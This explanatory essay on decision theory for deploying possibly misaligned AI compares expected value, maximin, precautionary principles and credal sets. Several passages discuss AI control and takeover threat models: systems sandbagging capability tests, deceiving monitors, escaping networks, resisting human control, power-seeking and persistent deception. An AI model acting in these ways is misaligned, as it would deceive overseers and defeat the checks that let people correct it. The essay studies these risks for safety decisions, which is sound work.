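These decisions again depend on p. Assume that the developer has already ruled out D, and that further safeguards would cut the loss from 600 to 60. At the optimist's estimate of one in a million, this improvement is worth about 0.0005 units (540 × 0.000001). At the pessimist's estimate of 0.2, S has an expected value of −56 without the improvement, so the developer should withhold the system. The improvement raises that expected value to 52, so it is worth 52 units compared with withholding. The two advisers' valuations differ by a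 factor of almost 100,000.

A developer could avoid estimating p by refusing every option that exceeds the limit, which here means withholding the system until someone improves the safeguards. But this rule goes beyond an assumption about the system's goals, and it needs the same defence as maximin.

RobotCorp's case did not yet show that the agent was safe to deploy, so Barrett and colleagues asked instead whether the company should fund more work on the controls. They acknowledge that nobody had done what this question requires, which is to weigh the cost of the controls and of gathering evidence against the expected gains in productivity. They also note that the case included little about motivation, which is necessary for harmful behaviour according to British government guidance on malicious employees. An agent with no motivation to cause harm might never attempt the sabotage that the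 controls are meant to stop.

The gaps in DeepMind's argument leave its bound on c unproven, but they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm. Because c remains uncertain, a developer in that position has two disputed probabilities to deal with.

### Starting from destruction

*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an even more pessimistic position and shows why probabilities are still needed. It considers an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then looks for ways humanity could survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this method as one where a decision maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then asks what could prevent it.

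The paper identifies four routes to survival over the next few thousand years, and a difficulty with each:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. But money and talent are pouring into the field, and progress has been fast.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But developers are in a race, and each has reasons to continue.
- Alignment: powerful systems have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity. But they may compete with people for resources and resist human control.
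- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable systems that do have such a goal. But every safety method has some chance of failing.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. The paper counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. To find the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply their estimates of the chance that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Although they begin by assuming the worst, they still need a probability for every route.

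Stipulating misalignment amounts to assuming that the alignment route fails. The last column below shows the effect on five of the paper's illustrative forecasts.

| Chance that each route succeeds, in the order above | Probability of destruction | If alignment is assumed to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 43.2% |
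| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 59.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The stipulation reduces the ratio of the highest forecast to the lowest from 6,561 to 729. The remaining gap is still large because people also disagree about the other three routes. Similarly, a developer's advisers could agree to assume misalignment and still disagree about whether the safeguards would hold.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems will emerge. To keep the overall risk below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then succeed. The argument challenges optimists, but it relies on the paper's judgment that such confidence would be unreasonable. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues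 say that the difficulties they raise make success less likely but don't prove that alignment will fail.

Another philosopher, Dung, objects that the list of routes to survival may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check without any human control. Leaving out a route to survival makes destruction look more likely than it is, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound on the probability of destruction. Arguments that list routes to disaster may also leave some out, so they give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

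Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. An unlisted reason is possible but unlikely. The comparison favours their method, since people have seen many friends miss parties and nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that uncertainty about which states are possible affects any estimate of this kind. Dung's upper bound is also less secure than the arithmetic rule that p × c cannot exceed c, because the bound fails if forecasters are too optimistic about the listed routes.

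The choice of assumption also affects where people direct their efforts. Oversight calls for better ways to detect and disable misaligned systems. Alignment may call for cooperation, because Cappelen and colleagues think that trying to dominate AI systems could bring them into conflict with people. This idea is speculative, but if it is right, a developer who treated every system as an enemy might make misalignment more dangerous, and safeguards designed for the worst case could sometimes do harm in better cases.

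### How capable is the imagined adversary?

An assessor who assumes misalignment must also assume some limits on what the system can do. If it can deceive any monitor and break out of any computer, heavy safeguards are useless, and S loses 10,000 units just as D does. Withholding might not help either, because a system can do damage inside the developer's network before release. If withholding fails too, all three options have the same payoff under misalignment, and assuming misalignment gives no reason to prefer any of them.

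The goals need to be specific too. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes five forms of misaligned motive, including power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of the truth). Human reviewers might catch a system that tries to gain new permissions but be fooled by one that tells them what they want to hear.

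Assessors usually set the limit on a system's ability by testing it, but assuming that the system is misaligned makes the tests harder to trust, because it might deliberately do badly to seem harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues discuss two partial remedies. Developers can train the system on examples of strong performance at very similar tasks, which should make it harder to feign inability. They can also compare a series of increasingly powerful models and investigate any that do unexpectedly badly. Both remedies rest on assumptions that may fail for very capable systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that developers cannot ultimately rely on general tests of inability alone.

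Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. Developers can ask a team of people to attack the safeguards as a misaligned system would, but the team's failure is reassuring only if the team is better at such attacks than the system. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to demonstrate that a team was better. They thought it plausible, because people can learn from failed attempts, whereas a system that tried and failed would probably get caught. People can also use confidential knowledge of the company's security and get help from weaker AI systems that they trust. The researchers were unsure whether a team could be better than sufficiently capable systems.

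Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight must be nearly perfect to protect humanity for thousands of years, because small risks accumulate and AI systems keep improving. A constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year gives about a 63% chance over 1,000 years. They expect AI to help with safety research, but think new abilities would still at times outrun the safeguards.

A developer can make a narrower claim about one system over a short period. RobotCorp's safety case, for example, covers three months of use with one version of the model. A new version would need fresh approval before it could add code to the company's products.

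## Can a precautionary principle be made precise enough for AI?

A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its probability. Such a rule could let a developer or regulator act while experts still disagree about p, the probability of misalignment, without going as far as maximin. To apply one, the developer or regulator must decide how bad the possible harm has to be, how strong the evidence has to be, and what to do in response. They must also decide whether to judge each release separately, as RobotCorp's safety case did, or many together.

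### The parts of a precautionary principle

Precautionary principles entered law in West Germany in the 1970s, in response to problems such as acid rain and North Sea pollution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, this was partly because officials had often ignored early warnings of preventable damage. There are now more than 20 definitions of the principle.

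The philosopher Neil Manson identified a structure common to all versions of the precautionary principle. A damage condition describes the harm that matters, a knowledge condition describes how much evidence is required, and a remedy states what to do when an activity meets both conditions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares three well-known versions, which fit this structure as follows.

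| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | Harm to health or the environment | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |
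| Super-strong (testimony to the US Senate, 2002) | Significant damage to others or to future generations | The nature or likelihood of the damage is uncertain | Prevent the activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

The weak version only prevents a developer from citing the advisers' disagreement about p as a reason to put off heavy safeguards (S). The developer could still reject them as too expensive. The strong version does not mention cost.

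Under the super-strong version, the developer would have to withhold the system (W) until someone proved it safe. Kaivanto notes that this is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which he equates with a probability above 99% but below 100%. Two independent passes on the stronger test described earlier would lower the pessimistic adviser's estimate of p from 20% to about 0.25%, which meets the reasonable-doubt standard. But as long as some misaligned systems can pass the test, the estimate would never reach zero, however many times the system passed.

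European Union law lies between these extremes. In a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, cited in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), the European Commission wrote that judging whether a measure is proportionate to the desired level of protection "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". The EU's courts have ruled that authorities may restrict a product when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise and real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory.

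### Does precaution forbid everything?

A common objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* calls this the principle's most serious problem. Kaivanto gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which countries phased out to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to substitutes that did much less damage to it. But some substitutes were toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. The substitutes could also contribute to global warming. A regulator who had to prevent every threat of harm could not have allowed the old chemicals or the substitutes, and could not have banned refrigeration either.

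The developer would face the same problem in the example where an aligned system would help cure a fatal disease. There, the worst payoffs were −10,000 for deploying with ordinary safeguards (D), −60 for S and −200 for W. The principle rules out all three options if every possible loss counts as damage, but permits only S if losses must exceed 100 units to count. It therefore causes paralysis when its damage condition is broad enough to cover every option. A higher threshold can prevent this, but that threshold needs its own justification.

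Another reply is to require proportionate or cost-effective precautions, as the weak version does. This could mean either cost-effectiveness or cost-benefit analysis, which Druzin and colleagues distinguish. Following Sunstein, they take cost-effectiveness to mean achieving a chosen goal at the lowest cost. Suppose the goal is to keep any loss below 100 units. In the original table, both S and W achieve this, but if the system is aligned, S gives up only 20 units of benefit while W gives up 100. The developer should therefore choose S, whatever the value of p.

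Kaivanto instead counts a measure as cost-effective if its benefits exceed its costs. Moving from D to S passes that test only if p is above about 0.2%, so the optimistic adviser would reject the precaution and the pessimist would accept it. Under this reading, the principle gives the same answer as expected value. Choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal avoids the dispute over p, but someone must first set the goal, and people who disagree about p will probably disagree about how much protection is worth having.

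### Peterson's theorems

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that a precautionary principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely as a decision rule. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) presents and extends Peterson's two theorems.

The first concerns the principle that we should choose the option less likely to lead to catastrophe, and treat options as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose plan X has a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, while plan Y has a 1% chance of killing a million and a 2% chance of killing a billion. Each plan has a 3% chance of catastrophe, so they rank equally under the principle. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. This makes X better than Y, which contradicts the principle.

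A defender can escape this result by dropping the clause about ties, as Stewart acknowledges. Peterson's second theorem is harder to avoid. It uses a weaker principle that rejects an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and only if neither chance is negligible. This principle conflicts with the idea that a better chance of an excellent outcome can sometimes make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. If a 2% risk is sufficiently greater than a 1% risk, for example, the principle forbids accepting the extra percentage point even to cure every known disease.

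Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that Peterson's proofs assume people can compare the likelihoods of events and the values of outcomes, whereas defenders of precaution have in mind cases where people cannot. He adds that a precautionary principle can be a procedural requirement on how people choose policies rather than a decision rule. The philosopher Daniel Steel doubts there is a non-arbitrary way to say how much extra benefit would exactly offset a given increase in the risk of catastrophe.

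Stewart shows that the conflict remains despite these objections. His proofs hold even if some likelihoods and values can't be compared, and they don't need an exact offset. The second theorem requires only one case in which someone may accept the option with the sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe. Anyone who would accept such a trade even once must therefore give up this form of the principle, though the theorem doesn't show that precaution is absurd.

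He suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. A decision maker starts with a set of probabilities and keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. They then pick the remaining option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. If the developer's set runs from one in a million to 0.2, D is best at the bottom of the range and S at the top. W is eliminated because it is best only when p is above 57%. The lowest expected value of D is −1,920 and that of S is 52, so the developer chooses S.

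Bartha and several co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then using expected value. The order matters when safeguards can fail. In an earlier example, better safeguards failed one time in 1,000 but otherwise let even a misaligned system do useful work, so S had a higher expected value than W at every value of p. A developer following Stewart's order would choose S, while one who first minimised the chance of catastrophe would choose W.

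### One release or twelve?

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs, so that they don't have to prevent a tiny risk of catastrophe whatever the sacrifice. Stefánsson (2019) observes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that they then seem to need an exception for small differences in catastrophic risk, or a threshold below which the principle does not apply. But small risks add up, which is also the problem with treating very small probabilities as zero.

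Suppose precaution applies when the probability of catastrophe reaches 1%, and each new AI release has a 0.1% chance of causing one. An adviser would get 0.1% by multiplying a 1% probability that a system is misaligned by a 10% probability that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe after n releases is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of releases | Total risk of catastrophe | Reaches the 1% threshold? |
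|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | No |
| 10 | 0.996% | No |
| 11 | 1.09% | Yes |
| 12 | 1.19% | Yes |
| 100 | 9.5% | Yes |

No single release triggers the principle, but twelve together carry a risk of about 1.2%. A regulator who assesses each release separately would approve all twelve and then the next hundred, while one who assesses a year's releases together might stop the whole programme.

Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that most risks serious enough to trigger a precautionary principle build up over a series of decisions. The principle can therefore be effective only if it constrains the whole series, and the usual formulations do not state how. She adds that a principle covering a whole series creates its own temptations to delay.

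Suppose a precautionary principle limits the total risk of disaster from a series of AI releases to 1%, and each release independently carries a 0.1% risk. Ten releases carry a total risk of 0.996%, and an eleventh would raise it to 1.09%. Because the exact threshold is hard to defend, a developer can always argue that one more release makes no real difference. The developer can also ignore risks that have already passed, since after ten releases without a disaster, the next still adds only 0.1%. Counting the past risks would mean refusing the eleventh release even though it is no more dangerous than the first. But if developers consider only future risk at each step, the limit never takes effect.

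The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently. If all twelve would fail together because of a shared flaw, the total risk could be as low as 0.1%, and a safe record would be evidence that later releases are safe too. But many systems failing at once could do more damage than the same number failing separately.

Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI and notes that severity, like probability, can accumulate. She borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which a sudden event causes the catastrophe, and accumulative risks, in which systems gradually weaken one another until a shock brings them down. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades and could still borrow from one another when they ran short, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules until the whole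 system was fragile. Using AI across the economy, government and the military could create similar weaknesses. Regulators would then need something like the stress tests that central banks now use, because examining each AI system separately would not reveal the danger.

Vredenburgh doubts that a regulator can avoid choosing a scope by taking only those actions that every reasonable scope supports, because the scopes recommend opposite actions, leaving none that satisfies them all. If the regulator considers only the next release, the principle would probably favour it, because it brings large benefits and almost no added risk. But the principle calls for caution if the regulator considers the long series of releases to which it belongs.

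Her argument is strongest for intermediate estimates. With a 1% threshold, counting twelve releases instead of one doesn't change the verdict if the risk per release is below about 0.08% or above 1%. Suppose the developer's two advisers also think a misaligned system has a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe. The optimist's risk per release is then one in ten million and the pessimist's is 2%, so each would reach the same verdict for twelve releases as for one. But the choice of twelve is arbitrary. Over about 100,000 releases even the optimist's total would reach 1%, and a regulator might also have to count every other company's releases.

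Expected value largely avoids this problem because it has no threshold. If p is 1%, a single release has an expected value of −1 with ordinary safeguards and 78.6 with heavy ones. If payoffs add up across releases, the expected values for twelve releases are −12 and about 943. Heavy safeguards are therefore better whether the regulator assesses one release or all twelve. However, the regulator again needs an estimate of p.

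Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to settle the scope in practice. Since politicians have been short-sighted about climate change, she doubts they will choose a scope wide enough to justify banning powerful AI. A serious accident might create support for a ban, but accumulative risks may cause no such accident before it is too late. She also argues that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the accident's victims merely as a means.

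### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's risk to human survival. In their view, experts' warnings meet the damage condition in the Rio Declaration, and the lack of scientific agreement does not justify waiting. They compare this to climate negotiations in the early 1990s, when small island states feared that conclusive proof would come too late to save them.

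Their case for a duty rather than just a permission rests partly on a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The opinion linked precaution to states' general duty of due diligence and applied it where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also use the right to life in human rights law. This matters because human rights courts can already hear complaints, while it might be hard to find another international court that could rule on AI.

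Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the precautionary principle's legal status is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars think that in general international law it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues would also like AI developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, but they concede that shifting the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

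Even if a court accepted the duty, most of the developer's problem would remain unsolved. States would have to act with care, cooperate and regulate, but they could do so by requiring companies to use heavy safeguards or by banning the most capable systems. The argument doesn't include a probability at which stricter measures become necessary or the number of releases to count together.

### Red light, green light or wait

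Kaivanto tries to make the weak principle precise with signal detection theory, which statisticians use to decide how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. A regulator receives evidence about whether a technology is harmful and can make two mistakes. A false alarm stops a harmless technology, and a miss allows a harmful one. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the regulator should intervene if the evidence is more than L times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one, where

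L = (probability of harmless × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of harmful × cost of a miss)

If L is extremely small, almost any evidence justifies intervening, so the regulator has no reason to wait for more and gives the technology a red light. If L is extremely large, almost no evidence would justify intervening, so the regulator gives it a green light. In between, the regulator should "wait-and-monitor", because new evidence could change the decision.

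Suppose the developer intervenes by moving from D to S. A false alarm loses 20 units and a miss loses 9,940. With the pessimist's estimate of p, L is about 0.008, so the developer should use heavy safeguards unless the evidence is at least 124 times more likely for an aligned system than for a misaligned one. With the optimist's estimate, L is about 2,000, so S is justified only if the evidence is at least about 2,000 times more likely for a misaligned system than for an aligned one.

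The quality of the evidence then determines whether either adviser has any reason to look at it. Kaivanto measures this quality by the gap, in standard deviations, between the average test scores of harmless and harmful technologies. Suppose scores follow a bell curve. With a gap of 0.2, practically no test result would change either adviser's mind, so the pessimist would almost always impose the heavy safeguards and the optimist almost never would. With a gap of 3, both should respond to the results. The pessimist would then drop the safeguards for about 46% of aligned systems, and the optimist would impose them on about 15% of misaligned ones. Better tests can therefore reduce a dispute over p even when the advisers' initial estimates are very different.

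The model also requires the regulator to specify an intervention before calculating the loss from a mistake. Most precautionary principles leave the intervention vague. Regulators can keep some technologies in the wait-and-monitor range through "sandboxes", supervised trials with a limited duration and number of users. These limits reduce the harm from a miss while the regulator learns more.

Kaivanto does not think his model fits foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots. People can use them for so many purposes, including criminal ones, that nobody can list the possible interventions and the costs of getting each one wrong. He also expects interest groups to dispute the costs and probabilities. His model clarifies when to wait for evidence, but it requires an estimate of p, just as expected value does. He suggests that precautionary principles would be unnecessary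 if scientists and policymakers all reasoned with probabilities and explicit losses.

### When most surprises are unpleasant

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin made a different case for precaution in 2013. Suppose a regulator understands the consequences of one option well, while the consequences of another depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only the known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is.

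Dominitz and Manski (2026) restate this argument formally in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They add a state meaning "none of the above" to the usual list of states, and give every state a degree of membership between 0 (impossible) and 1. These weights need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Nobody can know the payoffs in the "none of the above" state, but a decision maker may be able to say roughly how much better the safer option would do there.

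For the optimistic adviser, D is better than S by almost exactly 20 units. The developer can use the adviser's probabilities as the weights of the two listed states and give the unlisted state a weight of m. If S would do between 1,000 and 10,000 units better than D in an unforeseen failure, the sum of the weighted payoffs is higher for S when m is above 0.02 (1,000m > 20) and higher for D when m is below 0.002 (10,000m < 20). Between those values the ranking is unclear. Under a weighted form of minimax regret, the developer would switch to S at about 0.002, because that rule uses the largest possible difference.

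A small allowance for surprises can lead even the optimist to choose heavy safeguards. But Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to put a number on m, and they plan to study whether decision makers find the idea useful. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that surprises favour the safer option, yet new technologies can bring pleasant surprises and safeguards can have unforeseen side effects.

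The assumption is easier to defend for choosing S over D than for choosing W over S. Heavy safeguards could plausibly limit the damage from failures that nobody foresaw. If they kept that loss to 60 units, no value of m would persuade the optimist to withhold the system, because S is 80 units better than W in the listed states and m cannot exceed 1. To justify W, the optimist would have to expect unforeseen failures that heavy safeguards could not contain.

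## Can a range of probabilities replace a single number?

Expected value needs a single value of p, the probability of misalignment, while maximin uses none. A developer could instead base the choice on the whole range of the advisers' estimates, from one in a million to 0.2. One argument for doing so is that, in some simple bets, reasonable people refuse to act on any single probability.

### Ellsberg's urns

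In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random pays $100.

Most people did not mind whether they bet on red or black, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio. No single probability fits these choices. Preferring the known urn for both colours implies that red and black each have a chance below 50% in the other urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

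In a second problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both. Some people changed their minds when they noticed the conflict. Many others kept their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him.

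Maximin cannot explain the pattern, since the worst outcome of every bet is winning nothing. Minimax regret cannot either, because adding yellow as a winning color to both bets leaves the regrets unchanged. Ellsberg proposed that people also care about the "ambiguity" of their information, which depends on its amount, type and reliability and on how far the sources agree. A preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg thought ambiguity could be high even when information was plentiful, if opinions and evidence conflicted, as with the results of research and development. Opinions and evidence also conflict in the dispute over misalignment.

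Ellsberg gathered these answers informally. Later experiments often found the same pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), though some suggest it is less common than people think. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may be able to influence the odds. If they are right, the choices are weak evidence that unknown probabilities need a separate decision rule. The habit could still help a regulator when a company asks to release a system it knows far more about than the regulator does.

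### A set of probabilities

A credal set represents an uncertain belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member has a precise probability. The developer's credal set contains every value of p from one in a million to 20%. Each member applies Bayes' rule to new evidence, so a pass on the stronger test described earlier changes the range to one in ten million to 2.5%.

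A set of probabilities preserves information that an average loses. If one adviser says one in a million and another says 20%, their arithmetic mean is about 10%, which is also the mean when both say 10%, so the average hides their disagreement. Similarly, someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in half of 100 tosses and to a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A credal set can represent the difference by assigning exactly 50% to the first coin and anything from 0 to 100% to the second.

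Isaac Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) distinguishes two reasons for using a range of probabilities. Some people think they are committed to one probability but cannot work out what it is. They should still make all their choices as if they had a single value of p. Others judge that the evidence does not justify settling on one value, and Levi developed his decision rule for them.

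### Choosing with a range

Across the advisers' range, the expected value of deploying with ordinary safeguards (D) runs from −1,920 to 99.99. For heavy safeguards (S) it runs from 52 to 80, and for withholding the system (W) it is always zero. D is best in part of the range and S in the rest, so the developer needs a rule for choosing between them.

Under maxmin expected utility, the developer scores each option by its lowest expected value across the credal set and picks the option with the highest score. The scores are −1,920 for D, 52 for S and 0 for W, so the developer chooses S.

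In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences lead to this rule. They kept most of the usual conditions on rational preference but weakened independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. In their version, mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed payoff must not change which is better, but mixing each with the same uncertain payoff may. They also assumed that people never dislike hedging. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn should be at least as happy to choose the colour by tossing a coin, because the chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains.

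Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they were comparing options by their lowest expected value across some set of probabilities. Like Savage's theorem, this result does not determine which set a person ought to have.

In the developer's table, no option does better as p rises, so every option has its lowest expected value at the top of the range. The rule therefore gives the same answer as expected value with the pessimist's estimate. But with Ellsberg's second urn, the worst case depends on the bet. A bet on black does worst if the urn has no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" does worst if it has no yellow ones. This is why maxmin expected utility produces the common choices, which no single probability can explain.

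Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. It permits D and S, and rules out W because W is best only when p is above 57%. This implies that the developer's probabilities are not enough to choose between D and S, but not that the two are equally good. Levi would let the developer use another criterion to choose between them. If that criterion is the highest minimum expected value, the result is Stewart's rule, which picks S.

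Levi objects that maxmin expected utility can recommend an option that is not best under any probability in the set. Suppose nobody knows which of two states is true. One gamble wins $55 in the first state and loses $45 in the second, and another does the reverse. Whatever the probabilities, at least one gamble has an expected value of $5 or more. But each could have an expected value as low as −$45, so the rule recommends refusing both. (If the person could let a coin pick the gamble, the expected value would be $5 in either state, and the rule would recommend that.)

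A mixture named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz also takes the best case into account:

score = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

The weight α expresses how cautious the decision maker is. D scores higher than S only if α is below about 1%. In this table, giving the worst case a weight of α is equivalent to using expected value with p at about 0.2 × α, so a weight of 1% corresponds to the break-even probability of 0.2%.

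Ellsberg proposed a similar rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst expected value and the expected value under a person's best estimate. The more the person trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. If the developer's best estimate were the geometric mean, 0.00045, D would come out ahead only if that estimate got more than about 99.2% of the weight. Ellsberg warned that his rule tends to favour familiar strategies over new ones. This is sometimes very risky, because people may feel confident about a familiar activity only by ignoring its dangers.

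The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, uses every probability in the set instead of only the extremes. The decision maker gives each probability a weight, finds the option's expected value under it, and applies a curve that makes bad values count for more. The option's score is the weighted average of the results. Suppose the developer gives the pessimist a 0.5% chance of being right and the optimist 99.5%. Ordinary averaging gives about 90 for D and 80 for S. With the curve −e^(−x/1000), D is as good as a guaranteed 68 units, while S stays at 80, so the developer switches to S. The model avoids relying entirely on the worst case, but the decision maker has to choose a curve and a weight for each probability.

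| Rule | D | S | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | −1,920 | 52 | 0 | S |
| E-admissibility | Best below about 0.2% | Best above about 0.2% | Never best in the range | D or S |
| Hurwicz mixture, α = 60% | −1,112 | 63 | 0 | S |
| Hurwicz mixture, α = 0.5% | 90 | 80 | 0 | D |
| Smooth ambiguity, as above | 68 | 80 | 0 | S |

Philosophers who support moderate caution in public policy give an example from medicine. A health service must choose between two treatments for a disabling illness. Patients have a well-being of 80 if treatment succeeds and 30 if it fails. The established treatment works half the time, so its expected value is 55. Limited evidence suggests that a new treatment has a 20% to 80% chance of success, so its expected value is between 40 and 70. The service need not invent a precise probability, and it may reasonably give the lower values more weight.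 If it gives the lowest value a weight (α) of 60% and the highest 40%, the new treatment scores 52, and the service should use the established one.

The defenders add that policymakers choose for other people and should respect those people's attitudes. Studies suggest that many people dislike unknown probabilities or are neutral about them, and that few seek them out, so mild caution is a fair compromise. On this view, a government may spend more on a threat of unknown probability, such as a new pandemic, than on a comparable threat whose probability it can measure, such as road accidents. The same degree of caution would lead the developer to choose S. It does not support W, because S has a positive expected value at every probability in the advisers' range.

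### Who sets the limits?

A range of probabilities avoids the argument over a single number only if people agree on its limits. In the developer's table, the choice under maxmin expected utility depends entirely on the upper limit.

| Highest p in the range | Lowest expected value of D | Lowest expected value of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 79.9 | D |
| 20% | −1,920 | 52 | S |
| 60% | −5,960 | −4 | W |
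| 100% | −10,000 | −60 | W |

The rule switches from S to W when the upper limit passes 57%. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the scores would equal the worst payoffs in the original table, and the rule would become plain maximin. The disagreement over p therefore becomes a disagreement over which estimates to include. Adding one adviser who put p at 60% would change the choice from S to W, even though the arithmetic mean of the three estimates would be only 27% and S would still have the higher expected value.

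With the new adviser included, E-admissibility would instead permit W without forbidding D or S, because widening a credal set can only add permitted options. The rule is therefore less sensitive to one alarmed adviser, but also less useful. If p could be anywhere from 0 to 1, it would permit all three options.

The philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who defend choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest, would count only the probabilities that are reliable enough. The developer would then need a standard of reliability, and the optimist and pessimist would probably disagree about that too.

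If the developer admits every probability, it also can never learn from tests. Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 0 at 0, and leaves a probability of 1 at 1 as long as some misaligned systems can pass. The full range would therefore stay the same after any number of passes. An upper limit of 99% would fall to about 50% after two independent passes on the stronger test, low enough for the rule to choose S. The pessimist's 20% would fall to about 0.03% after three, and the rule would then choose D. A developer who wants to learn from tests must therefore exclude the most extreme probabilities before testing begins.

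### Asking experts for more than a probability

A wide range may reflect strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using Dempster–Shafer theory to tell these cases apart. This mathematical treatment of evidence does not require certainty for and against a claim to add up to one.

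Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The observer can answer three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the "belief" is 1/6.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the "plausibility" is 4/6.
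- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from ignorance about the hidden sides. Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance dominates questions about AI catastrophe. For example, one study found that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

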